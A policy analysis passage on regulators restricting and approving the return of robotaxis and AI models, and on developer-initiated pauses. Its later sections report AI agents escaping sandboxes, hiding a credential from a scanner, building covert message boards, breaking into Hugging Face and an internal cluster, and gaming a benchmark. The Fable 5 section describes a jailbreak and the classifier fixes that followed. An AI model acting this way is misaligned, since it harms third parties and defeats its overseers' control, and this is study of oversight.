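For restart approval, the most useful part of this case is that Waymo's fix failed. Waymo describes its May freeway pause as voluntary, while the DMV said the November incidents happened despite a prior restriction and corrective actions. Whoever set the earlier limit, Waymo resumed service with software that had not solved the problem. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reported that Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the ban.

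The DMV has authority only within its own state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One state's finding can therefore affect operations elsewhere when all the cars run similar software. Other robotaxi companies have faced weaker measures. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab the day after its launch in Austin, but an investigation alone does not stop the cars from operating.

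### Baidu and China's permit freeze, 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan and stranded passengers. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cited unnamed people as saying that regulators had suspended Apollo Go in the city and stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationally. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, and the ministries involved did not comment.

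Under the licence freeze, companies could keep their existing services but could not add cars, start new trials or enter another city. The freeze resembles the production cap on Boeing, except that it also applied to Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled. A national freeze makes some sense if officials suspect that other companies' systems have a similar weakness. But it also penalises competitors for a failure that may have been Baidu's alone, and weakens each company's incentive to be more careful than its rivals.

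Officials asked local governments to carry out a full review and strengthen safety monitoring. Bloomberg reported in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the industry-wide review ended in late June and that some cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside.

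Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause of the outage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had fixed the fault or officials simply decided that the freeze had lasted long enough. China also has an interest in keeping pace with American robotaxi companies. In late 2024, regulators had already frozen approvals for several months to calm public anger in Wuhan over the threat to taxi drivers' jobs. A regulator with broad control over permits can use it for purposes other than safety, and published conditions make that easier to detect.

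### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. That article lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The Garante had used the same power against Replika, a companion chatbot, the month before.

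Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model, and had no check to keep out children under 13. It added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.

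On paper the order limited only the use of data. ChatGPT cannot answer a person without processing what that person types, however, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy altogether. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the limit, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to do the following:

- publish a notice explaining how it used data, including for people who had never used ChatGPT;
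- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
- give people a way to object to the use of their data, and to have false information corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- ask Italian users their age before letting them back in, submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May, and have the system working by 30 September;
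- run a public information campaign in the Italian media, starting by 15 May.

OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after about four weeks. The return was quick partly because the conditions were clear and mostly concerned notices, forms and settings, many of which an official could check from a web browser. No condition required the model to become more accurate. OpenAI said it could not correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete data instead. The Garante also let it return before it had built the age verification system, accepting a promise to do so by a set date.

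The block was easy to evade. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. A block that users can bypass in two days protects them poorly, although it can still put commercial pressure on the company.

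In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine over OpenAI's handling of personal data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. The ruling concerned the fine, and the limit on ChatGPT had ended almost three years earlier. A company may therefore comply with an urgent order long before any court considers whether the regulator was right about the law.

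South Korea placed a lighter restriction on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in February 2025. The company agreed to the privacy regulator's request to stop new downloads of its app, as Cruise had agreed to cut its fleet. Existing users kept access. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users got it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation in its posts to paying subscribers. Critics called this inadequate because subscribers could still make the images.

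Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under rules that require online platforms to keep prohibited content off their services. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI, and judged their replies insufficient because the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator said the block would last until there were effective safeguards. The Philippines blocked Grok the following week.

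X announced in mid-January that it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. The Philippines lifted its block after about a week. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place and that Malaysian authorities would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after accepting a letter from X setting out the steps it had taken, and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

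None of the three governments published a test that Grok had to pass. A regulator could have drawn up a set of prohibited requests, tried each one many times with different wording, and set a maximum number of failures. Such a test would have been imperfect, since users constantly find new jailbreaks, but it would have given stronger evidence than a letter. Despite the blocks, people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok through X or by using a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

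### Limits on exposure, and the absence of a capability limit

| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Limit | Condition for return | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2023 | Two crashes in one night | Request, backed by power over permits | Half the fleet: 50 cars by day, 150 by night | End of investigation and corrective action | Under 10 weeks, then suspension |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pedestrian dragged; incomplete disclosure | California driverless-car rules | No driverless operation | Steps completed to the DMV's satisfaction | Never lifted; GM withdrew after 13 months |
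| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak and privacy complaints | GDPR Article 58(2)(f) | No processing of data of people in Italy | Published list of measures | About 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy complaints | Request by privacy regulator | No new downloads | Changes to privacy practices | About 10 weeks |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | National laws on online content | Access blocked | Safeguards against such images | 3 weeks; 12 days |
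| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | Over 100 cars stalled | Not published | Local service suspended; no new licences nationally | Safety review; criteria not published | About 3 months |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars in closed work zones | California rules of April 2026 | No driverless cars on freeways | Evidence of safe response to work zones and emergency vehicles | No end date |

Most of these orders reduced exposure by limiting how often or where the system could encounter situations it might handle badly. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week and averages one bad incident every 50,000 miles will have about two a week. Halving the fleet reduces that to about one if the remaining cars drive as before, but each car is still as likely to make a mistake on its next mile.

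A fleet limit also caps the damage from a fault that affects every car at once. If Apollo Go had been running only 50 cars in Wuhan, no more than 50 could have stalled. Such limits are easy to enforce and suit harms that grow with the amount of use. They would do much less against an AI system that could cause a disaster in a single run, because one copy would be enough to cause it.

No regulator in these cases ordered a company to run a less capable model. The closest example was the change to Grok's image editing, which blocked one use without setting a capability level for the whole system. California can require a person in the car, which adds supervision but leaves the driving software as capable as before. The regulators had little reason to try anything more ambitious, because restrictions by road type, country or feature fit the problem closely enough. These cases provide no working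 example of how to reduce the capability of a general-purpose model after it has misused an ability needed for thousands of legitimate tasks.

The record is also too small to show whether restart approval makes AI systems safer. Waymo's return in July failed, but there is no comparison because Cruise never returned under the DMV's supervision. The chatbot orders ended within weeks and mostly concerned privacy or a single kind of image. Successful private requests from regulators may never become public, so the known cases probably overrepresent disputes that went badly. Even a complete list would include both companies that returned because they had fixed the fault and others that returned because the regulator had no good way to check whether they had.

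## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its models, and within hours Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile states. Many of the difficulties in this case arise because Congress did not write them for deciding when a product with a faulty safeguard is fit to return.

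### From launch to restoration

Fortune (2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to a limited group of companies and institutions, because it thought the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities made wider release too risky. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

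Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) also cites media reports of fears about unauthorised Chinese access. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

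The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, it required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, or face civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

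Daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How a licence requirement became a global shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes what it controls, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according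 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Lutnick cited two powers. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which BIS can use when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, among them China and Russia. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of that risk. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, on emerging technology. As reproduced by LegalFix, it permits interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

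Neither power fits the order very well. The first concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including customers in allied states. The second applies to technology that the government has identified through a process with a notice and comment period (FindLaw). Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

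The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to an Indian engineer in San Francisco is therefore an export to India, unless she has permanent residence. A chip maker can comply because it knows who its staff and buyers are. Fable 5, however, was available to hundreds of millions of people, and their billing addresses didn't show their citizenship.

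Many people also used the model without logging in to Anthropic's service. Greenberg Traurig warned that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents could pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. On a Friday evening, with penalties for mistakes, a complete shutdown was probably the only safe way to comply. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for verified American customers, which would have been closer to what the government had ordered.

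Users of Fable 5 see its answers but not its weights, so it is doubtful whether answering a prompt exports anything. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which a foreigner's use of software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no source code or technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

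The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this, which is called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the reply weak because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

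Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another legal argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. That argument would support a control on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Fable 5's filters could not block those answers, so the legal dispute would depend on a technical question. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the letter named the models and not their outputs.

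### How little a court could review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a company can normally ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision, for instance because it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code rules out such challenges to functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act, with two exceptions. It also exempts those functions from the APA's ordinary rulemaking procedure, including public notice and comment.

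A challenger can still claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside the powers that Congress granted, but the grounds for this claim are narrow. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. Commerce had listed the company over forced labour, and the company argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses. Judge Katsas, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, required proof that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute would not be enough. The court also deferred to the executive on national security, and the company lost.

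This standard would have weakened several of the arguments against the June order. Some rely on the BIS opinions and the 2016 rule, but these are the agency's own statements, and the court doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. Critics also argue that there would be little need for the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give BIS power over remote access, if BIS already had that power. The court gave no weight to a similar argument that the textile company made from a pending bill. A constitutional claim would probably have had better prospects, because section 4821(a) makes only parts of the APA inapplicable.

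One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Future orders of this kind may also end before a judge can rule on them if they are short.

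### The jailbreak and the repair

Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Most of the public evidence on how much this mattered comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave the same problems to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

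If these results are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The results are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because problems that Haiku 4.5 can solve are too easy to show the most a jailbroken Fable 5 could do. Testing the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete would have been more informative. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability of that kind, but its account includes no results from such tasks.

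Anthropic says it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, Amazon's researchers got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not dangerous ones. The two sides may have agreed on much of what happened but disagreed about whether it was a serious failure. That depends on whether an attacker could have used the same technique to get dangerous requests through.

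Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect them.

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It did not publish the number of attempts or say how much the testers varied the wording. If the classifier blocked exactly 99 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, although monitoring might stop them first. Anthropic says the few answers that got through may not have been detailed enough to help an attacker.

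The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user. This is the closest a general-purpose model has come so far to being derated under pressure from a regulator. However, no published order made this a condition, and Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce false alarms.

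The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's own favourable summary of an official test. If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards too, its tests can't fully explain why the government restricted Fable 5 in mid-June and released it at the end of the month.

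### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Neither side could cite an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published four criteria on 30 June. Spencer Fane likens the scheme to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

| Criterion | Would score low | Would score high |
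|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many targets or methods of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known and available online |

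On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain. That criterion compares what a jailbreak makes possible with what other available models can already do, so the same technique scores lower each time a rival releases a stronger model. This is a sensible way for a company to decide which fault to fix first, but a regulator also has to consider the total danger, which is hardly reduced when other models have the same weakness.

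For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that an attacker is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The proposal sets no score at which a government should restrict a model, or at which the model could return. It also does not say who would assign the scores, and a developer has an interest in a low one.

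### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick changed the restriction in two steps.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign persons | Same | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | Unchanged | "Appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners |
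| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Steps taken by Anthropic, and its commitments |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense because officials could check a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but not the public. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited talks with the company that had "yielded significant progress". He also kept the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

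The final letter was based on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the company had acted "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*. He reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers, who had represented Legion, note that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed and that the letter does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal before a new restriction.

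Anthropic's own account is more detailed. The company promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share each new safeguard with them for independent testing. It offered staff and computing for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

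These promises mostly concern future models and jailbreaks. Apart from the new classifier and CAISI's tests, little in the public terms bears on whether Fable 5 was safe to restore on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds more like approval of a product than a finding about exports.

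An informal limit on Mythos 5 seems to have remained after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on extending access to more of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only a short list of partners on 26 June, the same day as the partial approval for Mythos 5. It limited the release at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do, and gave them the partners' names. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks. Mayer Brown quotes the passage without naming OpenAI.

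This was not an operating restriction, because no failure had come to light and no binding order applied. It resembled the arrangement in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and work with the government to choose trusted early users. The executive order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing of AI models.

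OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so it is hard to say how voluntary it was. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Such pressure may be good for safety, because companies respond faster to a request backed by a credible threat. It also lets an agency obtain a restriction without stating a legal basis or issuing a decision that anyone could challenge, as the California DMV did when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

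### Whether the order was justified

Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order. Rozenshtein reports him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides showed that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that the government turned to export controls reluctantly after Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told Congress that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Dilyn Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence.

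Anthropic objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to block models. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing and for the government to be able to block models that this testing found unacceptably risky. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

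Others objected to the breadth of the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that officials would cut off close allies while loosening controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Many of those allies were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems, so the order took the tool from defenders as well as possible attackers. Rozenshtein noted that a ban on foreign nationals could also exclude some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the fault. Lutnick did not exempt those researchers until 26 June.

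The order also raised the suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw an escalation in the politicisation of AI, but added that Anthropic had encouraged such controls by constantly warning of danger. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Because that ruling concerned a different department and decision, it doesn't prove that Commerce acted in bad faith, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

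A restriction of a few days while government testers checked Amazon's report would have been defensible. The pipeline regulator restricted Keystone before it knew the cause, and nobody can take back the answers a model has already given to an attacker. The public evidence does not support a ban on every foreigner for more than two weeks, because weaker models could reproduce the findings. The government may hold classified evidence that would change this judgement, but it has not publicly claimed that the jailbreak exposed anything Anthropic's tests missed.

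### An order without a restoration standard

The letter of 12 June clearly had three of the five parts of an operating restriction. It limited who could use the models, set that limit at no foreign nationals without a licence, and gave the Commerce Department the power to decide. The letter stated the trigger only as a general risk of diversion, so Anthropic had to infer from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the reason.

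Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not what evidence the company needed for restoration, which limited the usefulness of the application procedure. In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked what criteria would end the requirement, what the timetable was, and who in the administration would decide. They wanted a reply by 26 June. No published standard for restoration is known, from before or after the controls ended.

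Keystone's operator knew from the first day what it had to show, while Anthropic had to find out by negotiating with the government. Negotiation may have been quicker, since the controls lasted only 18 days. But another developer whose safeguards fail can't learn from the case whether blocking a jailbreak 99 per cent of the time is enough, or whether it would also have to promise the government early access to its next model.

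## Pauses and restarts that developers decided for themselves in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted parts of their research several times without needing any regulator's approval. Some of the failures behind these pauses did more actual damage than the jailbreak that led to the June order against Fable 5. They happened in training, testing or internal use, so a ban on public release would not have prevented them.

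### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. It was more persistent than earlier models when it met obstacles. In one test it was instructed to post results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the task's documentation specified GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub. In another test it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

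OpenAI withdrew the model and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring.

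OpenAI published no counts from the replay, and no outsider is known to have checked it. One of the missed actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. An independent reviewer might have rated that above low severity. The model also did not necessarily attempt the same action in each replay, so a clean replay does not always mean that a safeguard worked.

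### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack came after a failed restart.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for completing tasks. In many of these runs, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. They did both through a server that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a note there for others on 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the server did not know that the agents had built a message board on it.

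On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests then resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used publicly exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also went back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19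 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

OpenAI resumed testing after fixing only part of the problem, as Waymo did when it returned to freeways the same month. OpenAI had fixed a server without understanding why it had failed. If someone had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour before testing resumed, the observations from May might have become known.

OpenAI had run these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. Tests of the public product alone could have missed most of that danger.

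### The August pause and the largest training run

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The company reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

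OpenAI had a second concern by then. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system at that level needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI therefore required all work on Astra to move to more secure environments.

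OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new conditions, which include stronger isolation between workloads and a system that monitors models' internal activity, actions and available reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it covers, an overhead that a company with a close rival would be reluctant to add.

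It is less clear how far the limits slowed OpenAI's research. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85 per cent of the decline. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. One would expect this if the danger lay in Astra alone, but a regulator that wanted to slow all of a developer's research would have to limit total computing or monitor where the freed capacity went.

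OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. The company published a lot about the attack, including a full technical report, but much less about how it decided the run was safe to resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports one relevant test, based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

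That is a striking improvement, but it concerns an existing version of Astra, while the run would train future versions. On 9 September, OpenAI also revised its description of how the test related to Astra's training and to the July attack. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The evidence for the monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but during its investigation it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for those same kinds of behaviour.

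Outsiders examined part of the incident. METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI over a total of six days. They mainly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research (2026) notes that the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they noted. They published the report on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted, but their task was to explain the agents' behaviour, not to approve a restart.

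### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August repairs did not prevent the September incident, in which a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to 2 September. This may be an error for 20 September, because Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the 1 October restart came 11 days after the pause began.

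This time OpenAI tested its defences before restarting by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and barred internet access for frontier training. Using agents was a much better test than replaying old failures because they could look for new routes.

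OpenAI concluded from the exercise only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A determined agent might still find a route that was harder to exploit, and OpenAI had already seen its agents persist for days on a task. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not comment on the evidence beforehand.

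METR and Redwood Research had reported the day before that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither had verified the fixes.

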